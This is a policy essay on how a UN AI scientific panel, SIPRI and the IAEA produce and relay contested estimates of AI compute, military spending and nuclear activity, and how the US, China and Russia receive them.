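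Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. A draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose them. But the public has not seen the declarations, as Tucker and colleagues complain. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

Such interests matter for a report that counts models and chips. In Stanford's count of notable AI models by organisation for 2025, Google ranked second with 12 and Alibaba, whose cloud business Wang founded, ranked third with 11. An employee of either company would have useful knowledge and a stake in the comparison.

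### The vote in February 2026

The consensus of August 2025 broke down in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so China and Russia did neither. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

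The American delegate objected to the Panel on grounds of sovereignty, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, but the American complaint was about who should assess AI, not about the quality of the evidence.

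Ukraine's delegate supported the creation of the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who he said had close links with Russian state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. He objected to the expert's ties, and Ukraine would presumably have raised the objection whatever the expert later wrote. A Chinese official might object to an American testing body on similar grounds.

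China's delegate asked the Panel to prioritize helping countries build their own AI capacity, and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The preliminary report, which appeared in July, contained no such rules, according to Tucker and colleagues.

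### How the 75% figure changed

Pilz and colleagues reported the American and Chinese shares of total performance "in our dataset". They noted that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, but they considered the distribution "broadly representative". Even the paper was not consistent about these limits, since a heading in its summary says that the United States "hosts 75% of AI supercomputers".

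The UN Panel used the figure three times, and each version is looser than the one before if they are arranged by how much they claim:

| Where the figure appears | What the share refers to | What remains of the caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, abstract and summary | Performance of the systems in the dataset | Limits of the dataset, its coverage, and the difference between location and use |
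| United Nations report, main text | The 500 "largest-known" clusters in 2025 | "Known", the year, the location and a reference |
| United Nations report, executive summary | "The world's top 500 AI supercomputers" | "According to recent estimates" |
| United Nations report, caption to a chart | Global AI compute capacity (US share only) | "Close to" |
| Fudan University commentary | "The world's top compute clusters" (US share only) | "About" |

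The main text keeps the most important word, "known", but omits the coverage estimate. It also seems to mistake the roughly 500 systems in the survey for the 500 largest of 2025. The survey included machines that were small by that year's standards and left out large ones that nobody had reported.

An official who reads only the executive summary would reasonably picture a complete list of the world's 500 largest machines. The summary gives no reference for the shares and uses the plural "estimates", although the main text cites only one paper.

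The caption goes furthest. It accompanies a chart of capital spending by large American cloud companies, which the caption describes as around three times the combined spending of the rest of the world and "consistent with" the United States hosting close to 75% of global capacity. The arithmetic works, since three parts out of four are 75%:

3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

But American companies also build data centres abroad, so their spending is a poor check on where computers are. The chart covers spending up to 2026, while the survey ended in early 2025. The match is also weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch AI supplied the spending data and helped write the survey.

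The looser wording did not make the American figure much less accurate. Epoch's later estimate of the American share of world compute, made by a different method, was 72%. The Chinese figure of 15% is further from Epoch's newer estimates, which range from just over 5% to about 10%, depending on which chips are counted. The UN report dates the 15% only to "2025", so a reader would not know that the data were already about 16 months old. The 15% also makes China look stronger than the newer estimates do, which may give Chinese institutions one reason not to object to it.

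### What the press and Fudan passed on

The UN's publicity did not use the shares. The launch statement from the United Nations (2026) describes an "independent scientific assessment" and contains no compute figures. It quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, as saying that certain realities are now "independently verified". Gill was talking about AI's unequal benefits, and "verified" goes well beyond the Panel's mandate to synthesise existing research. Secretary-General António Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" at the *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026).

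China Daily (2026) introduced the report as an independent scientific assessment that gives UN members a "shared evidence base", a description taken almost unchanged from the report's opening page. When the newspaper covered Stanford's AI Index in April, it named the American source.

Fudan's centre for global AI governance discussed the numbers in more detail. It wrote that the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the world's top compute clusters and produced 59 significant models in 2025, more than half the world total. It did not mention Epoch AI, Stanford, or Pilz and colleagues, and it left out China's 15% of compute and 35 models.

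These omissions change the UN report's meaning. Its executive summary says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. In Fudan's version, only the American share has a number, and China appears as a generous supplier of open models. The centre may have intended this, or it may simply have chosen the largest number to show how concentrated the industry is.

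The same centre names Stanford and Epoch as sources in its other work, so its scholars will evidently use American data without a UN label. But when they had a UN label, they left out the American names, and their readers had no way to know that a "UN" figure about American dominance came from American and British institutions.

### Other American data in the report

The compute shares are one of several borrowings. Three of the report's six figures use data from Epoch AI, and these are the three that chart AI's capabilities, spending and revenue:

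- The first shows the best scores on three benchmarks. On one of them, FrontierMath, the leading score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The discussion of the scores does not mention OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.
- Another shows Epoch's combined index of about 40 benchmarks, which rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. Beside it is METR's measure of the length of task that an AI agent can complete, expressed as the time a human expert would need. That length had been doubling every 6.6 months, and after October 2024 it doubled every 4.6 months.
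- The spending chart also tracks the revenue of AI companies, again with Epoch's data.

The captions name these sources, but the executive summary does not, and refers to METR's work only as "one study". In this case, the summary kept the most important caveat, that the result applies to "certain software tasks".

Tucker and colleagues see a contradiction in the report. It warns that AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own products, but Tucker and colleagues say its statements about capabilities rely heavily on "developer-adjacent evidence", including the estimate of how fast task lengths are doubling. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this. Their criticism is about independence from companies, but a Chinese ministry could make the same criticism about independence from the United States, since the producers of this evidence are all American.

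The Panel warns that evidence on AI's effects is concentrated in rich, English-speaking settings and that the infrastructure for testing AI is geographically concentrated. It did not apply this warning to its own compute and capability figures.

### Why the model counts differ

The United Nations report says that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Its cited source, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 50 for the United States and 30 for China.

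Stanford took its counts of these models from a snapshot of Epoch's database dated 12 February 2026. It warns that totals for past years change because Epoch keeps adding new and historic models. The simplest explanation for the discrepancy is that the UN Panel used a later snapshot. The Panel's count is 18% higher than Stanford's for American models and 17% higher for Chinese models, as one would expect if Epoch had added more of both under the same rules. The Panel also cites Epoch's model database elsewhere in its report. But neither the Panel nor Stanford has confirmed this explanation, and the reference gives no date for the data.

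The difference hardly affects the comparison, since the ratio of American to Chinese models is about 1.7 in both versions, but it shows how hard it is to trace a number through several publishers. Epoch decides which models are notable by criteria such as technical advances, historical importance and citations. Stanford HAI repeats that this is "a manual curation", not a census, and that a model with authors in two countries can count for both. The Panel repeats neither warning, and Fudan then gives the number 59 without a source.

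### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Britain started it after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and provides its secretariat. About 30 countries, including China, each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the first full edition, in January 2025. The UN, the EU and the OECD did too, but the experts who wrote the report kept control of the text.

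Governments chose their own advisers to the British-sponsored report but did not appoint its authors. For the UN Panel, governments could nominate candidates, the Secretary-General selected from the candidates, and the whole General Assembly appointed those selected as authors. A government whose candidate was not selected has no representative in the process.

The United Nations report cites the 2026 edition of the safety report at least seven times and lists it twice among its references. It also cites Bengio's earlier report for one of its main ideas, that policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. A co-chair's own work is a natural source for a panel with four months to write, but a foreign ministry should not count the two reports as separate confirmations on points where one cites the other.

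### Did the Panel add legitimacy or only a new label?

On a favourable reading, the Panel gave American data a legitimacy that its original producers could not. Experts from all five UN regions read the text, and none is known to have dissented publicly. Wang, who built one of China's largest cloud businesses, was well placed to notice a large error in the Chinese share. Chinese state media and Fudan's scholars accepted the report as common ground, and Fudan described it as a move from "a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence".

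Parts of the text also suggest that members from outside the West had real influence on it. The report discusses Chinese open models at some length, along with the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, for which it cites company posts in Russian. Its list of places where governments and developers already talk includes the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and Russia's AI Journey conference, so it probably differs from the list an all-American group would have written.

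But these additions are mostly in the passages on open models and governance. The report gives the compute shares without mentioning the Chinese government's published totals, which would have offered a partial check on those shares. So the members from China and Russia may have broadened the report's subject matter without changing how anyone measured compute.

A less favourable reading is that the Panel gave the UN's authority to numbers its members could not check. The public data on Chinese clusters are anonymous and rounded. The Panel synthesises research and does not collect data, and it handled 386 references in four months. Its report describes no attempt to verify the compute shares. The wording differs between the main text, the summary and the caption, which suggests that nobody compared the three passages closely with the original paper.

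Members could have checked the estimate in part, by tracing the American clusters and asking for the method behind the Chinese ones. Wang and Song might also have compared the total with what they knew. But if they had found an error, correcting it in public could have revealed information that Chinese operators keep secret, so their silence is only weak evidence that the 15% is right.

The value of the Panel's endorsement depends on how likely it was to catch a mistake. Suppose a ministry is 65% confident in an estimate before the Panel repeats it, and suppose the Panel always keeps a correct figure. If it would have removed a wrong one half the time, the ministry's confidence should rise to

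0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79.

If the Panel had only a one-in-ten chance of removing a wrong figure, the ministry's confidence should rise to about 0.67. If the Panel would never have removed one, the ministry has learned nothing. The haste, the anonymous Chinese entries and the loose wording all suggest that the Panel's chance of removing a wrong figure was low for the compute shares. A claim about AI in African languages or in Indian clinics may deserve more confidence, because several members have worked on such subjects.

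The Panel may still have made the figures more acceptable to quote in public. Officials who cite the UN avoid having to cite a rival, and Fudan's commentary shows how easily the rival's name can be left out. A stronger test would be a Chinese or Russian minister using the 75% and 15% figures in a negotiation, but no such case is on record. That minister would be quoting a body whose membership the United States voted against, though an American counterpart could hardly call the numbers foreign.

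The UN version offers little more than the original survey did for an agreement to limit compute. The report explicitly represents no government's views, and if China disputed the 15% figure, the Panel has no list of Chinese clusters that the two sides could check together. The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Oweke expects that the rules the Panel adopts before then for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts will determine whether governments treat it as an authority.

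## SIPRI: estimates from public sources by an institute in a small country

Unlike the UN Panel, which passed on other people's estimates, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes its own, on a subject at least as sensitive as AI. Every year it publishes figures for military spending, arms sales and nuclear warheads. In its latest count, SIPRI (2026) put American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, and estimated Chinese spending at $336 billion and Russian spending at $190 billion. Chinese and Russian experts have attacked SIPRI's figures, but institutions in both countries have also relied on them.

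### A Swedish foundation with foreign donors

Sweden established SIPRI on 1 July 1966 to study conflict, cooperation and the conditions for a stable peace. The Swedish government still has a good deal of influence over the institute. It appoints the members of the governing board, which decides the research agenda, and chooses the chair from nominations by the board, the researchers and the staff unions. It also appoints the auditors, one of whom worked at the foreign ministry in 2024, according to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2024*. The current chair, Stefan Löfven, is a former Swedish prime minister, and the director, Karim Haggag, is Egyptian.

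The Swedish parliament's core grant to SIPRI was 28.4 million kronor (about $3 million) in 2025, a quarter of the institute's income, according to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026). The grant was the same in 2020, so inflation has reduced its value. A second Swedish grant fell from 32.5 million kronor in 2022 to 15 million in 2024, when SIPRI lost half its equity. The institute therefore depends heavily on project money, mostly from Western governments and the EU.

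SIPRI publishes a list of its donors and says it refuses money from anyone who tries to influence its findings. The 2020 list includes 1.37 million kronor from the Chinese embassy, slightly less than the US State Department and the American aid agency USAID gave together. The list does not give the purpose of the Chinese money. The embassy is absent from the 2023 list, which includes USAID, Australia's defence department and the defence ministry of "The Republic of China (Taiwan)", a name that Beijing rejects. Taiwan gave 177,000 kronor, less than 0.2% of SIPRI's income that year. So small a sum could hardly have influenced SIPRI's findings, but a Chinese official who wanted to dismiss them could cite it.

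In January 2021, SIPRI's governing board had members from Russia (Vladimir Baranovsky), India and Algeria. The institute's *Governing Board* page now lists nobody from Russia, China or India. The closest link to China is Brian Wong, who joined in 2026 and was the first American employee of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

### Starting from the government's own figure

SIPRI uses only open sources. It prefers governments' budget documents, then works that quote them, such as NATO and IMF statistics, and finally journals and newspapers. According to its *Sources and methods*, SIPRI treats official figures as accurate until it has convincing evidence to the contrary, and adjusts them mainly when they leave out something it counts as military.

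SIPRI's definition of military spending covers the armed forces, defence ministries, military research, pensions and space programmes, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. SIPRI also counts financial military aid as the donor's spending, which raises the American total. A sharp cut in this aid was the main reason American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025.

SIPRI starts with China's official military budget and adds estimates of spending it leaves out, so a critic in Beijing only has to dispute the additions, whereas Epoch AI estimates China's compute without using the official Chinese total.

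SIPRI makes no spending estimate for a country that releases no official data, so a government can avoid an estimate by publishing nothing. Outsiders can still see the total of Russia's national defence budget, but the classified share rose from an estimated 73% in 2024 to about 79% in 2025, so they know less about what the budget pays for.

### What SIPRI adds to China's budget

China's official defence budget for 2019 was 1,213 billion yuan ($175 billion). In *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, Tian and Su (2021) put actual military spending that year at 1,660 billion yuan ($240 billion), 37% more. Their revision replaced an older SIPRI method, which the political scientist Shaoguang Wang had devised in 1999 and which gave 1,803 billion. The two methods break down as follows, in billions of yuan:

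| Item | Old method | Revised | Basis of the revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,213 | 1,213 | Chinese budget documents |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 112.1 | 139.9 | Chinese budget documents |
| People's Armed Police | 224.6 | 123.6 | Chinese budget documents |
| Extra military construction | 69.4 | 0.1 | Chinese budget documents |
| Extra military research and testing | 173.9 | 172.6 | SIPRI estimate |
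| China Coast Guard | none | 11.1 | SIPRI estimate |
| Arms imports | 10.0 | 0.5 | SIPRI estimate |

Published Chinese figures therefore make up 89% of the revised total. SIPRI estimated the other 11%, or 184 billion yuan, and nearly all of that is research spending. By comparison, about a third of Epoch's total for compute in China comes from its model of smuggling.

To estimate research, SIPRI starts with the central government's published budget for science and technology. It subtracts the share that goes to civilian agencies that publish annual reports, using data for 2011 to 2014. It assigns the rest to agencies with military or security roles and assumes that 90% of their money has a military purpose. For later years it raises the result in line with the whole science budget. SIPRI itself describes such figures as "educated guesswork". If the military share were 50% instead of 90%,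 the research item for 2019 would be

172.6 × 50/90 ≈ 96 billion yuan,

and China's total would fall by just under 5%, to about 1,583 billion. Without any of the three estimated items, the total would still be 22% above the official budget.

The coast guard figure is rougher but matters much less. Tian and Su took two earlier estimates of the coast guard's budget and counted half of it as military, which gave 5.6 billion yuan for 2015. They then increased this by 16% a year, their figure for the fleet's growth based on *The Military Balance*, a British yearbook. Any reader can check with a calculator that four years of growth at 16% would bring it to about 10.1 billion yuan, not the 11.1 billion they published. The difference is less than 0.1% of China's total.

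SIPRI's claim that its estimates never rest on assumptions or extrapolations seems inconsistent with both calculations. A critic can also question including some items taken directly from Chinese budgets. About 52 billion yuan of the payments to soldiers is for demobilisation, which SIPRI's general definition excludes. Tian and Su argue that allowances for veterans help maintain the armed forces, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably ask whether SIPRI treats allowances for American veterans the same way.

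### How Chinese documents lowered the estimate

Wang had assumed that the military accounted for 5% of state construction spending, a share taken from data for 1949 to 1979. SIPRI applied this share until the construction figures ran out in 2006, then increased the result in line with China's economic growth. Tian and Su found the reported figure for military construction in 2019 in finance ministry tables. It was 96 million yuan, and the old method had produced a figure more than 700 times as large. Tian and Su think the reported figure is probably too low, by a few hundred million to a few billion yuan, because it may omit building on islands in the South China Sea.

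Tian and Su also reconsidered arms imports. Chinese sources had said that the defence budget already covered them, while some Western analysts suspected a separate account. Nearly all the Western publications Tian and Su found on the subject either cited Wang or assumed the separate account existed. Because they had no firm evidence for it, they phased arms imports out of the estimate between 2010 and 2020.

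The largest reduction came from the People's Armed Police. Until a reform that began in 2017, this force included firefighters, border guards and units that guarded forests and gold mines. After these units left, Tian and Su could see how much the remaining force cost, and they also removed the estimated cost of the civilian units from earlier years. This lowered the estimate for 2018 by 82.7 billion yuan.

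SIPRI thus moved towards the Chinese government's account on construction and imports. It has been less careful about explaining the change. Its methods page still describes the old construction formula, so anyone who followed it would not arrive at the revised estimate.

### Disagreements with Washington

American estimates of Chinese military spending used to be much higher than SIPRI's. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China spent $80 billion in 2002, more than double SIPRI's figure and four times the official budget, according to *SIPRI Report on China Disputes U.S. Findings* (2009), a reposted article about SIPRI's 2007 Yearbook. The Pentagon's estimate for 2007 was $85 billion to $125 billion, roughly twice the official budget. Elisabeth Sköns, who led SIPRI's work on military spending, objected that the Pentagon published only dollar figures, so readers could not tell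 whether it had found more spending in yuan or had just used a different exchange rate. In a later commentary, a SIPRI researcher was "very sceptical" of Western estimates that were at least double the official figure.

By 2019 the Pentagon's estimate had become the lower one, at $200 billion, compared with SIPRI's old figure of $261 billion and its revised figure of $240 billion. Tian and Su note that the gap between the Pentagon's estimates and China's official budget has been shrinking, and take this as a sign that China now includes more of its military spending in the budget.

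These disagreements probably help SIPRI's standing outside the West. SIPRI has published figures well below the Pentagon's and later above them, which should reassure a Chinese reader who may suspect that a Western institute repeats what Washington says. Its 2021 revision also cut its estimate of China's military spending by $21 billion, which an institute trying to exaggerate a Chinese threat would have been unlikely to do.

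SIPRI can disagree with Washington and still be wrong, however, and all its estimates of China's military spending are higher than Beijing's official budget. Washington has also used SIPRI's estimates when they helped its case. In 2007 Richard Bitzinger, an analyst in Singapore, criticised the Pentagon for supporting its own range with a SIPRI estimate of $141 billion. That was about three times SIPRI's usual figure for 2005, probably because it allowed for lower prices in China.

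### Chinese objections and Chinese uses

In December 2020 SIPRI published the 2019 sales of the world's 25 largest arms companies for which it had data. Four Chinese companies made 16% of the sales, and two Russian companies made about 4%. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said that calling China the second-largest arms seller was an overestimate that fed talk of a "China threat", and that Russia was probably still second. A Russian expert, Vasily Kashin, told the newspaper Izvestia that SIPRI had left out more than half of Russia's military enterprises.

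Both objections appear in DefenseMirror's *Chinese Analysts Question SIPRI data* (2020). Kashin's point is a fair warning against ranking countries by a list of 25 companies. But to close the gap with China, the missing Russian firms would have needed sales of about $44 billion, over three times those of the two listed Russian firms. Song may have been thinking of exports, as DefenseMirror's headline writer was, but SIPRI's figures covered all sales, including those to a company's own government.

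Song also responded in June 2023, when SIPRI estimated that China's nuclear arsenal had grown from 350 warheads to 410 in a year. He said the figure "lacks concrete evidence", according to Global Times' *Experts refute foreign speculations, accusations about China's nuclear arsenal modernization* (2023). This criticism is stronger than it would be against the spending estimate, because China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, so SIPRI has no official number to start from. When asked about the estimate, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first and gave no figure. The newspaper added that the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, but this comparison supports China's case only if its arsenal is as small as outsiders believe.

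Xiao Tiefeng, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, both used and rejected SIPRI's data in a single essay. In *Misconceptions About China's Growth in Military Spending*, Xiao (2013) divided SIPRI's spending figures for seven countries by population. China came last, with $95 per person against $2,213 in the United States. In the next paragraph, Xiao wrote that SIPRI exaggerated China's total, and that official figures would make the amount per person 30% lower. Xiao also argued that the armed police should not count as military, and that international comparisons should use each government's own data.

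In the 2020 and 2023 cases, Chinese commentators objected to figures that made China look like a strong military power. Xiao relied on SIPRI to show that China spends modestly. Chinese newspapers, by contrast, welcomed the figures in Stanford's AI Index that made China look strong. AI compute belongs to both science, where a high ranking is welcome, and weapons, where it is awkward. Beijing's reaction to a compute estimate may therefore depend on whether the estimate appears in a report about industry or one about military power.

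The Chinese foreign ministry prefers to defend its own data. In 2024 an American admiral questioned China's growth figures and its rising defence budget. The ministry called China's military spending "open, transparent and reasonable" and pointed to its reports to the UN, according to The Business Standard's *China stands by economic data, says defence spending 'transparent'*. Tian and Su had found that these reports add little detail. In the same reply, the ministry supported its growth figures with forecasts from two American banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, so it will evidently use American sources that support its case.

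### The Russian edition of the Yearbook

SIPRI's main publication is its Yearbook, which first appeared in 1969. SIPRI lists full Chinese translations for 1999 and for every year from 2002 to at least 2015, and the Swiss defence ministry helps pay for translations. In 2025 the institute also issued summaries in 14 languages, including Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian.

The Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow translates the Yearbook into Russian. According to IMEMO's *Outline of remarks at the presentation* (2016), it also adds a supplement by its own experts on topics that the Russian side selects, so readers get SIPRI's figures and a Russian view of world security in one volume. The two institutes were also linked through Baranovsky, who was IMEMO's deputy director while he sat on SIPRI's board.

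The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Russian state helped to create, calls the Yearbook one of the world's most reliable sources on its *SIPRI Yearbook* page and says it serves most of the Russian government. The page adds that many Russian officials and officers do not read English well enough to use the original. The council was promoting its own translation project, so some of this is advertising, but it still suggests that Russian officials have used the Yearbook for information and not just for quotations. SIPRI (2017) reported that representatives of government organisations also attended the Moscow launch of the 2016 edition.

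The partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. IMEMO's *Russia* (2022), the supplement to the 2021 Yearbook, discusses the war under its official Russian name, the "special military operation". The two institutes presented that edition together, and a search found no later edition.

### Sweden in NATO

Sweden belonged to no military alliance when it founded SIPRI, but it joined NATO in March 2024. A Russian critic can now point out that a NATO member appoints SIPRI's board and pays a quarter of its costs. SIPRI also measures Sweden's military spending, which rose by 24% in 2025. SIPRI's researchers brief NATO officials, and in 2024 they gave four briefings on climate change and security to planners at the Swedish Defence Command.

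SIPRI has kept some contact with Chinese and Russian experts. In the year Sweden joined NATO, it reported bringing together more than 35 experts from China, Russia, the United States and the EU for a two-day workshop on reducing cyber risks. Its method for estimating military spending has not changed with Sweden's foreign policy, and most of its estimate for China still comes from documents that the Chinese finance ministry publishes.

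It is unclear whether Russian or Chinese comment on SIPRI has become more hostile since Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Song and Kashin objected earlier, when Sweden was still non-aligned, so neutrality did not protect SIPRI from criticism. Baranovsky had also left the board by 2024. Even if Russian comment has hardened, the invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions could explain it as well as NATO membership could. Chinese coverage would be a better test because China is not at war with a country that NATO supports. A researcher could compare what Chinese newspapers wrote about the 2021 and 2025 Yearbooks and count how often they mentioned Sweden's alliance.

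### Trusted for comparisons

Both sides find SIPRI convenient to cite, partly because people believe its figures. Xiao's comparison would not have persuaded readers who thought those figures worthless. Xiao also needed a single source for seven countries' data, rather than seven separate defence budgets. For similar reasons, the UN's 2025 report on military spending draws extensively on SIPRI's data.

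Governments and their experts seem to trust SIPRI most for broad comparisons and trends, where an error of 5 or 10% makes little difference. SIPRI recommends much the same use, since it considers its data better for following one country over time than for comparing countries closely. It estimates that the United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025 and China $336 billion, a ratio of 2.8 to one. If SIPRI had overestimated China's spending by a tenth, the ratio would be about 3.1 to one, which would change few arguments.

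A treaty that limited military spending would need much more precision. The armed police alone make up 7% of the 2019 estimate, and Xiao rejects their inclusion. SIPRI could not settle such a dispute by looking at the accounts, because it has no inspection rights, unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate.

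## The IAEA: inspection rights, political disputes and shared sampling

SIPRI works from documents that governments choose to publish. The IAEA, based in Vienna, can send inspectors into a country to check what its government has declared. The IAEA therefore has much stronger evidence than SIPRI, but governments have criticized it far more harshly.

### What the agency's findings rest on

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. A government declares what it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare their measurements with the operator's records. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which they send to the agency's laboratories near Vienna and to approved laboratories in member states. The cloths can pick up uranium particles years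 after the material was removed, and analysts can measure how far it had been enriched.

The treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept these inspections. They have admitted inspectors only under limited voluntary agreements, so the countries with the most AI compute have never accepted the agency's full powers over themselves.

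About 2,500 people from more than 100 countries work for the agency, and its statute forbids them to take instructions from any government. A government can still refuse individual inspectors, and Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced ones in 2023. Member states fund the regular budget. The United States pays about a quarter, and China is the second-largest contributor.

The director general reports the inspectors' findings to a board of 35 member states, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations and whether to refer it to the UN Security Council. So a government on the board can accept every measurement in a report and still vote against the conclusion other governments draw from it.

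### Iraq: contradicting the largest funder

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, noted that their legal powers came from the treaty and from Security Council resolutions (quoted in UN News, *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*). The American and British governments said Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival.

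By then the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had not inspected before, according to ElBaradei's statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Inspectors had sampled air, water and soil, driven about 2,000 kilometres with radiation detectors in three weeks, and interviewed Iraqi scientists.

One dispute concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. American officials said they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Inspectors collected designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. They learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and had changed them later as their copies kept failing. This explained why the specifications looked odd for a rocket. The agency concluded that the tubes were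 probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

The other dispute concerned documents, supplied by several governments, that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that they were "not authentic". The American and British allegations were based on these documents, according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*, but Britain later said that its own claim rested on other intelligence.

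In his statement, ElBaradei acknowledged that any verification involves uncertainty, and he promised further work on the tubes and on magnets that could be used in centrifuges. He also suggested that Iraq had become more cooperative under growing international pressure. That pressure included an American army on Iraq's border, so the inspectors owed some of their access to the US government, whose claims they were contradicting.

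ElBaradei had already reported in February that his team had found no banned nuclear activity, and had asked for more time. President Bush refused and doubted the report's accuracy, according to Infoplease's *Mohamed ElBaradei, 2003 News*. After the March statement, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Iraq was doing. Cheney had a point about the record, since inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared sites before the 1991 Gulf War without discovering a secret weapons programme. But he was judging the agency's credibility by its past performance, which Cash and colleagues call a proxy, and did not address the new evidence about the tubes.

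The United States invaded Iraq later that month. In 2004 its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, reported that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991. This finding went against the US government's interest, and it settled the matter for most people. The Nobel committee gave the 2005 Peace Prize to ElBaradei and the agency.

The agency gained the most trust among governments that had opposed the Iraq war and wanted inspections to continue, including those of France, Germany, Russia and China. It had contradicted the United States, its largest funder, just before the war, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Washington controls it. Its relations with the Bush administration remained poor, and in 2005 the administration tried to block ElBaradei's reappointment before giving way. The agency's record in Iraq did not win it lasting trust in Iran, whose government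 has a different complaint.

### Iran: uranium particles and Israeli documents

In 2018, Israeli agents took thousands of documents about Iran's past nuclear work from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel shared material from them with the IAEA. Israel's prime minister publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared. The agency judged Iran's explanations not credible.

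In May 2025, the agency reported to its board that Turquzabad and other undeclared sites were linked to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran replied that the report recycled old accusations based on Israeli forgeries. The agency cannot prove to outsiders that every document is genuine, but the particles are evidence that does not depend on the documents. Its treatment of the Niger papers also shows that it does not simply pass on what member states supply.

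Iran has a better argument about how the agency chooses where to look. The agency relies partly on tips, most of which come from the governments with the best intelligence services. Israel has not signed the treaty, so inspectors could not follow up comparable documents about Israel's weapons. Even if each finding about Iran is right, the findings as a whole could reflect the priorities of Iran's enemies. CAISI's tests raise a similar problem because American officials choose which results to publish.

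The United States, Britain, France and Germany then proposed a resolution declaring that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards obligations. The board passed it on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Eleven members abstained, including India, Brazil and South Africa, and two did not vote. It was the board's first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years.

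The votes followed political alignments more closely than any dispute about uranium particles. In February 2006, Russia, China and India had all voted with the United States to report Iran to the Security Council. Relations between the great powers had worsened since then, though the evidence had not weakened. The United States had also left an agreement limiting Iran's programme in 2018, so a government could blame Washington for the crisis without doubting the inspectors.

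### Losing access after the strikes

Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States joined nine days later. Iranian officials accused the director general, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack with a biased report. A hardline Tehran newspaper called for his execution as an Israeli spy. Grossi told CNN during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said this too late. The timing made the accusation plausible to many Iranians, but Israel had been preparing the operation for months, and no public evidence shows that the report caused the attack.

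Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law on 2 July 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, but the agreement collapsed after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions later that month.

In November 2026 the agency still had no access to the bombed sites. Since the June 2025 war it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the war. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

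The largest gap is in the agency's knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. It puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for 10 bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type that sustains a nuclear explosion, for each bomb:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

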